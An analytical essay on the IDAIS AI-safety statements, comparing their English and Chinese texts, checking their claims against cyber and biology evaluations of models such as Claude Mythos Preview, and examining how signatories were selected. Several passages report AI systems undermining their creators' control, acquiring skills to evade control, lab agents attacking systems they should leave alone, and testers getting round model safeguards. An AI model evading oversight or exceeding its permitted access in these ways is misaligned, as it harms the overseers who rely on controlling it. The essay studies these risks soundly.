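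The English and Chinese footnotes define non-state actors differently, and the differences are too large to be a slip. The English definition requires them to be non-governmental and to have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese defines them as actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权), adds that their motives include ideology and economic gain, and mentions neither intent nor capacity. The difference matters for private companies that hack foreign networks for a ministry, which are a sensitive subject between rival states. Such a company is non-governmental, so the English definition plausibly covers it, but the ministry has authorised its work, so the Chinese definition does not.

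### Beijing and Shanghai

For the Beijing and Shanghai statements, the comparison uses lines that IDAIS features on its website. The Beijing signatories wrote in English that international "coordination" helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and that humanity needs to coordinate again. The Chinese version uses 合作 ("cooperation") both times. Rivals can coordinate by agreeing not to interfere with each other, while cooperation suggests working together, so the English historical claim is easier to defend. "Coordination" also fits the rest of the English text better, since IDAIS presents the red lines there as "an international coordination mechanism".

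The featured line for Shanghai differs between the English and Chinese versions of the page. The English line is the claim about existing systems that undermine their creators' control, while the Chinese line is about ensuring the alignment and human control (对齐与人类控制) of advanced AI for human well-being. This is not evidence that the full texts differ, but people who skim the page will see an alarming finding in English and an uncontroversial goal in Chinese.

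### "Public good" and 安全

The Oxford and Venice signatories both called AI safety a "global public good". Economists define a public good as something people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others. Public goods are often underfunded because everyone can wait for somebody else to pay. The Venice translation uses the standard Chinese term, 全球公共产品. The Oxford translation uses 全球的共同利益, the "common interest of the world", which means only that everybody has a stake in AI safety.

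The most likely reason is that "good" has two senses in English, and the translator took "public good" to mean the general welfare. This made little practical difference, because in both languages the Oxford sentence also asks for public and private investment. The English term was the same in 2023 and 2024, so the change in the Chinese wording does not mean that the signatories adopted a new idea.

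The newer term has a different problem. A report from Fudan University uses the closely related 国际公共产品, "international public goods", for AI technology that China supplies to other countries, such as open-source models and digital infrastructure. A Chinese reader who knows the phrase from discussions of development aid may think first of supplying AI technology, whereas the Venice signatories wanted states to provide safety together.

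The word 安全 is ambiguous because it means both "safety" and "security". AI researchers who write in English generally use "safety" for preventing harm from a system's own behaviour and "security" for protection against attackers. In the Oxford statement, "information security and model safety" became 信息安全和模型安全, which uses 安全 for both. In the London statement, 生物安全 stands for both biosafety, which is about accidents with dangerous organisms, and biosecurity, which is about theft and deliberate misuse. The Venice signatories called for "secure verification methods", but the Chinese, 安全验证方法, could just as well mean methods for verifying safety.

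Official Chinese documents use the word too. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* calls for equal emphasis on development and 安全, which the official English version, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, translates as "security". A Chinese official can therefore read the Venice statement's central claim as being about AI security. That reading would make the proposal odder, because the signatories wanted states to keep this area separate from their strategic competition, which is usually about security.

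The ambiguity of 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security", matters more in slogans and in claims that China and the West "agree on AI safety" than in the detailed passages. For example, both versions of the Venice statement mention misuse and loss of control, and readers can understand these dangers without deciding which meaning of 安全 is intended.

### Slips, edits and missing estimates

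Careless translation explains much of the difference between the English and Chinese wording. The Venice statement's translation renders "safety case" in three ways, as a highly credible argument (高度可信的论证), a literal "safety case" (安全案例) and a safety report (安全报告). A Chinese reader could take these for three separate requirements. In the summary of the proposal, the translator also dropped the words "prior to deploying", which set the deadline for the developer's argument. The London translation merges the last two recommendations on biology into one.

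Similar errors occur in translation from Chinese to English. Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an English news item about the Oxford meeting, wrongly identifies Andrew Yao as a professor at Berkeley. Chinese puts a person's title before the name, and the translator attached Russell's title to Yao. The item also uses "intolerable risks" where the signatories wrote "unacceptable", apparently because somebody translated the Chinese version back into English.

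Deliberate adjustment is a less convincing explanation for most of the differences in the table, because it is hard to find a consistent editorial policy behind them. The Chinese text multiplies the deaths by ten, which would alarm readers, but cuts the financial losses, which would reassure them. The Oxford changes mostly make the text stronger, while the Venice remarks on timing make it weaker.

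The wording of a few passages does look deliberate, such as the footnote on non-state actors and the Oxford signatories' warning that even aligned AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". In the Chinese version of that warning, AI may damage or weaken existing social mechanisms (社会机制), a vaguer term that need not include the government. Somebody may have preferred a phrase that would not trouble the authorities. But "institutions" is also hard to translate, and the Chinese sentence is still a warning.

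A third possibility is that the translator worked from an earlier English draft. This would explain the London footnote, and it might also explain the figures if the signatories changed them late. The Venice statement has two English versions, the IDAIS text in AGORA and the one in Noema. The Chinese matches the AGORA version on funding for safety research, so the Venice translator had that text or one very like it. There is no comparable evidence about which text the London translator used.

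None of these explanations accounts for why the errors remained. There were weeks to check the London text before Tsinghua AIR posted it with the name of its founder, Zhang, in the headline. If the signatories had worked out an estimate of the money and lives at stake, somebody would have been more likely to notice that both figures were wrong. The passage reads more like a general statement that the stakes are enormous. Numbers with a definite source or purpose were carried over correctly: the one-third of research budgets in the Oxford statement, the one-year horizon of the London forecast, and the mid-2025 date for AI's ability to help non-experts in a laboratory.

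The errors are only moderate evidence that the group had no firm estimate. Those numbers are easier to translate than trillions, and busy professors may not proofread a translation even when they care about the figures.

The two versions agree more on what the dangers are than on how certain, close or severe they are. In both languages, the signatories hold that advanced AI could escape control, that it is making serious attacks easier, and that defences lag behind. No Chinese passage denies a danger that the English asserts. But the versions differ on whether AI will or only may pose a risk of extinction, whether human-level AI is imminent, and how much damage to expect within a year. A single adverb or round number in either version is therefore weak evidence of what the signatories believe.

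The use of 将 ("will") in the Chinese translation of the Oxford statement also doesn't show that Chinese scientists fear extinction more than their Western colleagues. The same people signed both versions, if they saw both, and the translator may not have been a signatory. Dated drafts in both languages, especially with participants' comments, would help explain the difference. There would be a real disagreement about probability if a China-based scientist had asked for 将 and the others had declined to put "will" in the English. But a translator's addition just before publication would not be evidence of what the scientists believed. The drafts might also explain why only some of the participants (部分与会者) signed, according to Tsinghua AIR's account of the Oxford meeting.

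## The research behind the factual claims

Several sentences in the Shanghai and London statements describe what AI systems can do now, so readers can compare those claims with test results without knowing who drafted the statements or how well they were translated. The London signatories cited no studies, but their wording often follows recent research closely enough that readers can identify it.

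### Flaws in every major operating system and browser

The obvious source of the London sentence about flaws in every major operating system and browser is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, ten days before the meeting opened. The American developer did not plan to make the model generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post from Anthropic on the same day, that the model could exploit such flaws when a user told it to.

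The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model in one paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. One flaw the model found was 27 years old and would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one the next morning. This gives some support to the signatories' view that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, though employees of an AI company are not typical amateurs.

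Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document that let readers confirm later that the company already had it. Readers cannot tell from a hash whether the document is correct, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were "difficult to verify". The three examples in Anthropic's announcement concerned OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and a video library called FFmpeg, and did not include a browser, Windows or macOS. The London signatories probably had to trust one developer for the word "every", and they also extended a claim about one model to "frontier AI systems".

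Part of the claim has since held up. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes the browser's developers, who fixed 271 vulnerabilities they had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. They had little reason to invent flaws in their own product. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in a 22 May update that people had assessed 1,752 apparently serious flaws in open-source software. Six outside security firms did nearly all of this work. They and Anthropic confirmed that 90.6% were real and rated 62.4% of the total as serious. These checks support the claim that AI can find flaws in heavily used software, but they don't cover every major system, and attackers can't always exploit a real flaw.

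In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. The second objection is fair, and it also applies to the London sentence. The first does not weaken the signatories' case, because if other models are just as good, more systems have the dangerous ability than Anthropic suggested.

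### Tests by the British government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, also had access to Mythos Preview. Its researchers had built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete control, which they estimated would take a human about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

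In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, focused on operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment), in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed that simulation, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. So within weeks of the London meeting, a second organisation had tested models from two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the plural in "frontier AI systems" had better support than when the participants signed.

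AISI did not test the claim about operating systems and browsers. Its simulations measure whether a model can string together many steps of an attack, which is closer to the signatories' statement that AI can carry out operations that used to take specialists weeks. Even that match is loose, because 20 hours is less than three working days. The tests were also easier than real attacks, because AISI had given the model a way into the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. A hospital with old software may well be weakly defended, but an air traffic control system, which the signatories also mentioned, should be well defended.

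### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The London list of AI's skills in biology resembles a line in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of tests on models released up to October 2025. AISI found that the best models had overtaken experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving problems in laboratory work. The London signatories named the same three skills in the same order. (A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work.)

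If AISI is the source, that would explain a mismatch in dates. The signatories wrote in April 2026 that AI had gone from well below the experts to above them "in two years", but the models AISI tested had already overtaken biology PhDs on its open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024. For that skill, at least, "two years" fits the period of AISI's testing better than the two years before the London meeting. The questions were hard enough that PhD holders scored only 38% on the biology set. The best models later beat that score by up to 60%, which would put them at about 61%.

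AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is very probably among the "controlled studies" behind the London claim of substantial help with virology protocols. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the figure as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the effect, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%. That would make the AI group 2.7 times as likely to succeed, which is still a large effect.

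A feasible protocol produces a virus only if somebody can carry it out, and the best public evidence on whether people can is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 had the internet without AI, and the other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters on dangerous answers do not explain the results.

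The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, against five in the internet group (6.6%). These successes were too few to show much about the effect of AI on the whole sequence. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

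Hong and colleagues therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helps, but it might also have no effect or make success less likely. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. But the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

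The London signatories wrote that by mid-2025 AI systems could help non-experts with "some steps of laboratory work". The date and the reference to steps suggest that they had this trial in mind. If so, "some steps" accurately describes what Hong and colleagues found, but the sentence leaves out that the AI group did no better on the main outcome. Elsewhere the signatories went further and wrote that AI was putting "lower-level biological capabilities within reach of non-experts". That fits the results for growing cells, but not those for the whole procedure.

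AISI's internal studies suggest otherwise. Transformer quotes the institute as finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). But a few novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues also succeeded without one. Until AISI publishes how a comparison group did, its finding is weak evidence of how much the AI contributed. The trial is also limited as evidence about current AI, because its participants used models that are now more than a year old.

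Yoshua Bengio, who signed in London, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI's abilities in this area increase real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons. The London signatories listed the abilities but left out most of this uncertainty.

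### Systems that work against their makers

The Shanghai signatories claimed that some AI systems already have both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' control. AISI's tests support the claim about capability better than the claim about propensity. The Trends Report describes models that are getting better at some of the skills they would need to evade control, but it reports no evidence yet that they spontaneously copy themselves or hide their abilities. These findings don't refute the Shanghai claim, which covers more kinds of behaviour than those two and rests on examples from other researchers, but they show that a well-informed body could accept the capability and still have doubts about the propensity.

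This claim, unlike those about cyberattacks and biology, has a visible Chinese research effort behind it. Shanghai AI Laboratory submitted its own analysis of the risks on 22 July 2025, the day the Shanghai meeting opened. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, 2025) has 36 authors and 97 pages, and its summary ends with an appeal for collective action. The Shanghai signatories listed by IDAIS include Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, research scientists at the laboratory; Pan Xudong, an associate professor at Fudan University; and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Some signatories therefore worked at institutions that do their own research on these risks, in China as well as in the West.

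Experts disagree widely about how likely a future loss of control is, and some call it implausible, according to an account of the same International AI Safety Report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Better experiments on how today's models behave would not necessarily settle that disagreement.

### The one-year forecast so far

The London forecast about non-state actors and state-level cyberattacks covers the year ending in spring 2027. Almost half of that year had passed by early October 2026, and the evidence does not yet show whether the forecast is correct.

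The trend in what models can do favours the signatories. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that the best models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it thought that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it changed the figure to 4.7 months. If the length doubles every d months, then after a year it has grown by a factor of

2^(12/d)

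which is about 2.8 for the older estimate and 5.9 for the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend. AISI warns that it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that it cannot yet tell whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a new trend.

The forecast, however, depends on who gets access to such models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it believed that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 6 October 2026 it announced three levels of access to its advanced cyber capabilities for security professionals who qualify. If such controls work, a lone individual with minimal capacity should not get access. But AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's supervision. AISI estimates that open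 models trail proprietary ones by four to eight months. Counting from April, an open model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and December 2026, early enough for the forecast to come true. That estimate is for general performance, and the gap may be wider for cyberattacks.

The most convincing confirmation of the forecast would be a documented case in which a criminal group or an individual with few skills used AI to do something that only states could do before. None of the test results or company reports discussed here contains one. Anthropic's May update describes outsiders who broke into an email account and made fake phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million transfer from a bank. AI helped the bank stop the payment, but the update does not mention whether the criminals used it too. Victims often cannot tell what tools an attacker had, so non-state actors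 could gain the capabilities on the forecast schedule without anybody outside noticing.

Incidents in which a laboratory's own agents attack systems they were supposed to leave alone during a test should not count as successes for the London signatories' forecast. The signatories wrote about people who intend to misuse AI, and an accident inside a well-funded company gives those people no new access. Such incidents can still be serious. They reveal something about what the models can do, and they are relevant to the Shanghai signatories' worries about control.

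Their separate warning that significant damage was likely within the year is also unresolved. The slow pace of repairs is some evidence for it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and only 75 had been patched. Anthropic said that many of its reports were recent, but also acknowledged that maintainers could not keep up, and some had asked it to slow down.

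### One source or several

How much the signatories' agreement adds to this evidence depends on where each of them got it. Suppose that a laboratory is four times as likely to report a result if a claim about AI is true as if it is false. One such report then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three laboratories test the claim separately and all report the result, the combined ratio is

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

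If thirty scientists read one laboratory's report and sign a sentence based on it, the ratio is still close to 4. It rises a little if some of them have examined the methods, because their signatures are then evidence that the work is sound, but signatures are no substitute for another laboratory repeating the experiment.

The London claim about operating systems and browsers was close to this situation in April. The biology claims had a somewhat broader base, since AISI works for the British government and Hong and colleagues are mostly at Active Site, an American research group. But all the research identified above for the London claims comes from Britain and the United States, so Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang probably weren't reporting matching results from Chinese tests when they signed the statement. The Shanghai claim is more likely to have been discovered separately, given the research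 at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Even there, laboratories in two countries can make the same mistake if they use each other's tests or examine the same models.

Although the lack of Chinese tests makes the China-based signatures less useful as evidence about AI, it makes them more interesting as evidence about the group. Shared notions of validity are one of the harder marks of Haas's epistemic community to observe, and accepting a rival's experiments is a fairly direct sign of them. Accepting these experiments was not politically easy. In the announcement that contained the claim about operating systems and browsers, Anthropic also named China among the sources of state-sponsored cyberattacks and wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". The China-based scientists could have left the sentence out on the grounds that they had no way to test an unreleased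 American model.

That objection would have found support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built on US companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. The London signatories may have avoided the problem by not naming Anthropic or AISI. But scientists can sign an unsourced sentence without saying whose evidence they found convincing, so the signatures are weaker evidence of shared standards than a citation would have been.

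A more explicit sign is Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July. Its contributors include researchers from Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and the Chinese company Huawei, as well as from Western institutions. They set joint priorities for research on evaluating AI systems and assessing the risk of losing control of them. People who agree on what to test may still disagree about the results, but they will find it easier to identify what they disagree about.

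The London signatories recommended that each leading AI jurisdiction, particularly the United States and China, develop its own capacity to test frontier systems for cyberattack and biological capabilities. In biology, they wanted the authorities to have early access to the most worrying systems, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". If Chinese testers had such access to American models, or American testers to Chinese ones, they could repeat each other's experiments before anyone signed.

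## Who was invited and who signed

Few of the signatories ran the experiments behind the statements, so how much their signatures add as evidence depends partly on how they came to sign. Thirty signatures from a cross-section of Chinese and Western AI researchers would be a small opinion poll, but if the organisers had picked people they already knew to be worried, we would learn little from the signatures about what anyone else believes.

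### Counting the names

From the Oxford meeting in 2023 to the Shanghai meeting in 2025, 58 people signed at least one statement, for a total of 106 signatures. The table uses the names IDAIS listed under each statement, taken from a mirror of its website.

| Statement | Signatories | China-based | First-time signatories | Scientists | Organisers and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 19 | 4 | 19 | 13 | 3 |
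| Beijing 2024 | 24 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 5 |
| Venice 2024 | 31 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 32 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 9 |

China-based signatories are those whose main post is in mainland China, whatever their nationality. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister listed without a post, but not the two signatories from Singapore. The column for scientists covers people listed as researchers or research institute leaders in AI, computing or a related subject such as mathematics. The last column covers people who led or worked for a body that organised or hosted the meeting, including Adam Gleave, a SAIF board member.

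The table stops at Shanghai. For London, Tsinghua IIIS names the four conveners and adds "numerous other prominent AI researchers worldwide".

Another version of the IDAIS list, arranged by person, gives slightly higher totals of 20 for Oxford, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. It adds Conor McGurk, SAIF's co-founder, at Oxford and Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song at Venice. The lower figure is probably right for Oxford, because the list CHAI published with the statement also has 19 names and omits McGurk. The Venice total is harder to settle, because the organisers named Zhang as one of the scientists who convened there and it would be odd if he had not signed.

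The IDAIS site is a poor record of where people worked when they signed, though its names are more reliable. Under the Beijing statement of March 2024, it describes Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate, but he won the prize that October, so someone evidently updated the entries later. The entry for Karine Perset of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists an MIT professorship that appears to belong in someone else's entry. These problems don't change the totals much.

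Of the 58 people, 28 are scientists by this rule. Counting three AI company executives and Gleave, who leads a research organisation, would raise the number to 32. On the stricter count, 18 of the Shanghai text's 32 signatories were not scientists, although Concordia AI described the text as signed by "top Chinese and international scientists". The 18 included political scientists, a law and governance scholar, company executives and three SAIF employees.

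Whether this is a weakness depends on the claim. A diplomat may be a better judge than a computer scientist of whether states could verify an agreement on red lines. But the Shanghai statement's boldest claim was that AI systems have a propensity to undermine their creators' control, and a diplomat has little independent basis for judging that. The relevant number of signatures for that claim is closer to 14 than to 32.

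### Colleagues, deans and hosts

Six people signed all four statements: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Only Yao is based in China. Ya-Qin Zhang also signed all four if the longer Venice list is correct. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the series, and Gleave and Heide run the two organisations that have organised it, so their repeated agreement with its conclusions is not surprising. Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, is the only person who signed every statement without having helped to start or run the series.

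Nearly half of the 25 China-based signatories work at institutions that hosted one of the meetings or that employ a convener.

| Institution | China-based signatories | Connection with the series |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Xu Wei | Employs two of the conveners; Yao, He and Xu also belong to the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a host in 2025 |
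| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | A host in 2024 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao, Fu Jie | A host in 2025 |
| Elsewhere | 13 others | None as host |

Some signatories work for other signatories. Yao is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, where Xu Wei is vice dean and He Tianxing is an assistant professor. Yao is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where both are principal investigators. There is no sign that Yao pressed either of them to sign, but an assistant professor who doubted one sentence might decide not to argue with the dean who had helped to found the series. The same applies to Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, SAIF researchers who signed in Venice and Shanghai alongside Heide, their executive director.

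The mix of China-based signatories partly follows the host. All three BAAI signatories signed in Beijing, where BAAI was co-host, but only two signed in Venice and none in Shanghai. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had no signatory in Beijing, two in Venice and two in Shanghai. Eight of the 13 China-based people who signed in Beijing did not sign in Shanghai.

The absence of Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, from the Shanghai list probably had more to do with who was invited, or who was free that week, than with his opinion of AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that he signed an international call for red lines in September 2025, two months after the Shanghai meeting. Its signatories wrote that some advanced systems "have already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior", which is close to the Shanghai text's bolder claim about existing systems.

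Some IDAIS signatories also appear in other joint texts, including that call. Transformer notes that many of the call's more than 200 signatories had signed the Beijing statement. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists three IDAIS signatories among the initial names: Gleave, Tang Jie and Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI. The list in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes four others: Siddiqui of SAIF, Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media regulator and the German standards expert Sebastian Hallensleben. IDAIS lists Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, as executive director of Singapore's institute. Because the IDAIS statements, the red lines call and the Singapore document involve some of the same people, they are not three separate confirmations.

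The main known funders share the organisers' concern. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513, made under the American funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $450,000 for the dialogues, in grants from 2025 and 2026. Open Philanthropy has also given $2.5 million to GovAI, the centre where Heide and another Oxford signatory, Elizabeth Seger, were research scholars in October 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's programme director for AI governance, was an initial signatory of the red lines call. Foundations normally fund work they believe in, and the grants are not evidence that a funder chose any participant. But neither the organisers nor their main known funders had an obvious reason to seek out sceptics.

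### What selection does to the evidence

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people observed were chosen for the trait one wants to measure. The distortion can be very large. As an invented example, suppose that China has 400 senior AI scientists and that they sign a warning only if they share the concern it expresses. Thirteen of them could sign whether 60% of the 400 share that concern or only 5% do.

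If the organisers invited 13 people at random and all of them signed, the probabilities would be roughly

0.60^13 ≈ 0.0013 in the first world

0.05^13 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-17 in the second

The likelihood ratio is 12^13, or about 10^14, in favour of widespread concern, so thirteen signatures would practically rule out the possibility that concern is rare. These figures treat each invitation as an independent draw. Since nobody can take two seats, the exact probabilities are lower, about 0.0011 if concern is widespread and 9 × 10^-20 if it is rare, and the ratio is even larger.

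Now suppose that the organisers know who is sympathetic and fill all 13 seats from that group. The first world has 240 sympathisers and the second has 20, so the organisers would get 13 signatures in either world, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1. A reader who knew how the organisers had chosen would learn almost nothing from the signatures about the other 387 scientists.

Even in the scenario where most scientists are worried, 13 randomly chosen invitees would all sign only about once in 800 tries. A long list with no dissenters therefore suggests that the organisers either invited people who were likely to agree or published only the names of those who did. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed in Beijing, described "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK. Sympathisers would be likely to agree whatever Chinese scientists in general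 thought.

The signatories could be mostly people worried about AI risk even if the organisers did not screen anyone for their views. IDAIS presents itself as a gathering "to mitigate extreme risks from AI", and a scientist who thinks such risks are fanciful will probably decline to attend. Someone who attends and remains unconvinced can leave without signing. Invitation, attendance and signing each favour people who are worried.

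Real organisers are presumably somewhere between the two extremes. They know some people's views well and guess at others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an invited scientist turns out to share the concern 95% of the time in the first world, where sympathisers are easy to find, and 80% of the time in the second. The ratio for 13 signatures is then

(0.95 ÷ 0.80)^13 ≈ 9.3

This is modest evidence that concern is widespread, but it assumes that the 13 China-based signatories in Beijing decided independently. Three were from Tsinghua and three from BAAI. If colleagues at the same institution always signed or refused together, there would have been only nine separate decisions, and the ratio would drop to about 4.7. The example also overstates the evidence by treating all 13 as AI scientists, when only eight were.

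The signatures do set a minimum, because however carefully the organisers chose, they could not fill 13 seats with sympathisers unless at least 13 existed. Over the four meetings, 15 different China-based scientists signed. That would be just under 4% of the invented population of 400. Sympathisers could still make up only 5% of that population, but the organisers would then have had to find and persuade three quarters of them. Each new name makes it a little harder to maintain that only a handful of people are concerned, but repeat signatures from the same person do not raise the minimum.

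The China-based signatories include three Tsinghua deans, a former president of Baidu, the chairman of BAAI, a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. After the Beijing statement, there was good reason to believe that at least some senior figures in Chinese AI took loss of control seriously and would say so in public alongside American colleagues. The selection effect does not weaken this conclusion, because one such person is enough to establish it.

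The company signatories are harder to explain by an interest in safety conferences. In Beijing they were Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and Tian Tian of the AI company RealAI, along with the investor Edward Tian. The co-founder of Stepfun, another Chinese developer, signed in Shanghai. Such people have commercial reasons to dislike mandatory registration and spending rules, so an organiser who wanted a quick, unanimous text could have invited people more likely to agree. They may also have come for the meetings with senior officials that were part of the Beijing programme.

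### The organisers' best reply

The organisers could reply that nobody meant to conduct a poll. Their own talk of bringing together "senior scientists" supports this, as does Noema's reference to "top foundational AI scientists" from China and the West. If the aim is to inform governments and prepare for cooperation, it makes sense to invite people governments listen to. A random sample of Chinese AI researchers would consist mostly of people unknown to ministers.

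Including more sceptics would not necessarily have made the statements more informative. They might have weakened every claim until nobody could dispute it, and the statements already contain enough claims like that. It is useful for a group of worried experts to specify their concerns, as long as readers do not mistake the result for the opinion of the whole profession.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a related case for dialogue led by scientists, who are used to expressing uncertainty and having their work criticized. It cites the Beijing meeting as proof that such exchanges can continue despite political rivalry. It also warns that scientific venues are not free from political influence, that some scientists are politically biased, and that a few states, companies and prominent thinkers still dominate high-level gatherings.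 The last complaint fits IDAIS fairly well, since the signatories' listed posts outside China are in North America, Europe and Singapore, with none in India, Japan, Africa or Latin America.

The reply would be more convincing if the organisers' headlines were as modest as the aim. The Venice announcement began "Western and Chinese scientists: AI safety a 'global public good'", which suggests that the two groups as a whole agreed. The selection effect rules out that inference, and a headline that said "Thirty-one people, about half of them scientists" would not have invited it.

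The group of signatories has widened since 2023, when only four China-based people signed. The cumulative number of signatories grew from 19 to 32, then 47 and 58, but by a smaller proportion each time. First-time signatories made up 54% of the Beijing list, 48% of the Venice list and 34% of the Shanghai list.

The slowdown in new signatories is mostly on the Western side. In Shanghai only three of the 17 signatories from outside mainland China were new: Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Maria Eitel. Eight of the 15 China-based signatories were new. Two of the eight worked for the hosts and a third, Tse, runs an AI safety organisation, so they were easy to find. The other five were two researchers from Fudan University, two from CAICT (an academy under China's industry ministry) and the co-founder of Stepfun. Those five are the best evidence that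 concern in China extends beyond the organisers' contacts, though five people are very few for a field of that size.

### The names that are not there

The lists of signatories do not include everyone who took part. The organisers named Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai, but he is not among the 32 signatories. He may have disagreed with the text, attended only the opening, or thought that a director's signature, unlike a researcher's, would be taken as the laboratory's own. Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie of the same laboratory signed, so it evidently did not forbid its staff to sign. Tsinghua AIR reported that only some of the Oxford participants signed, but did not identify the rest.

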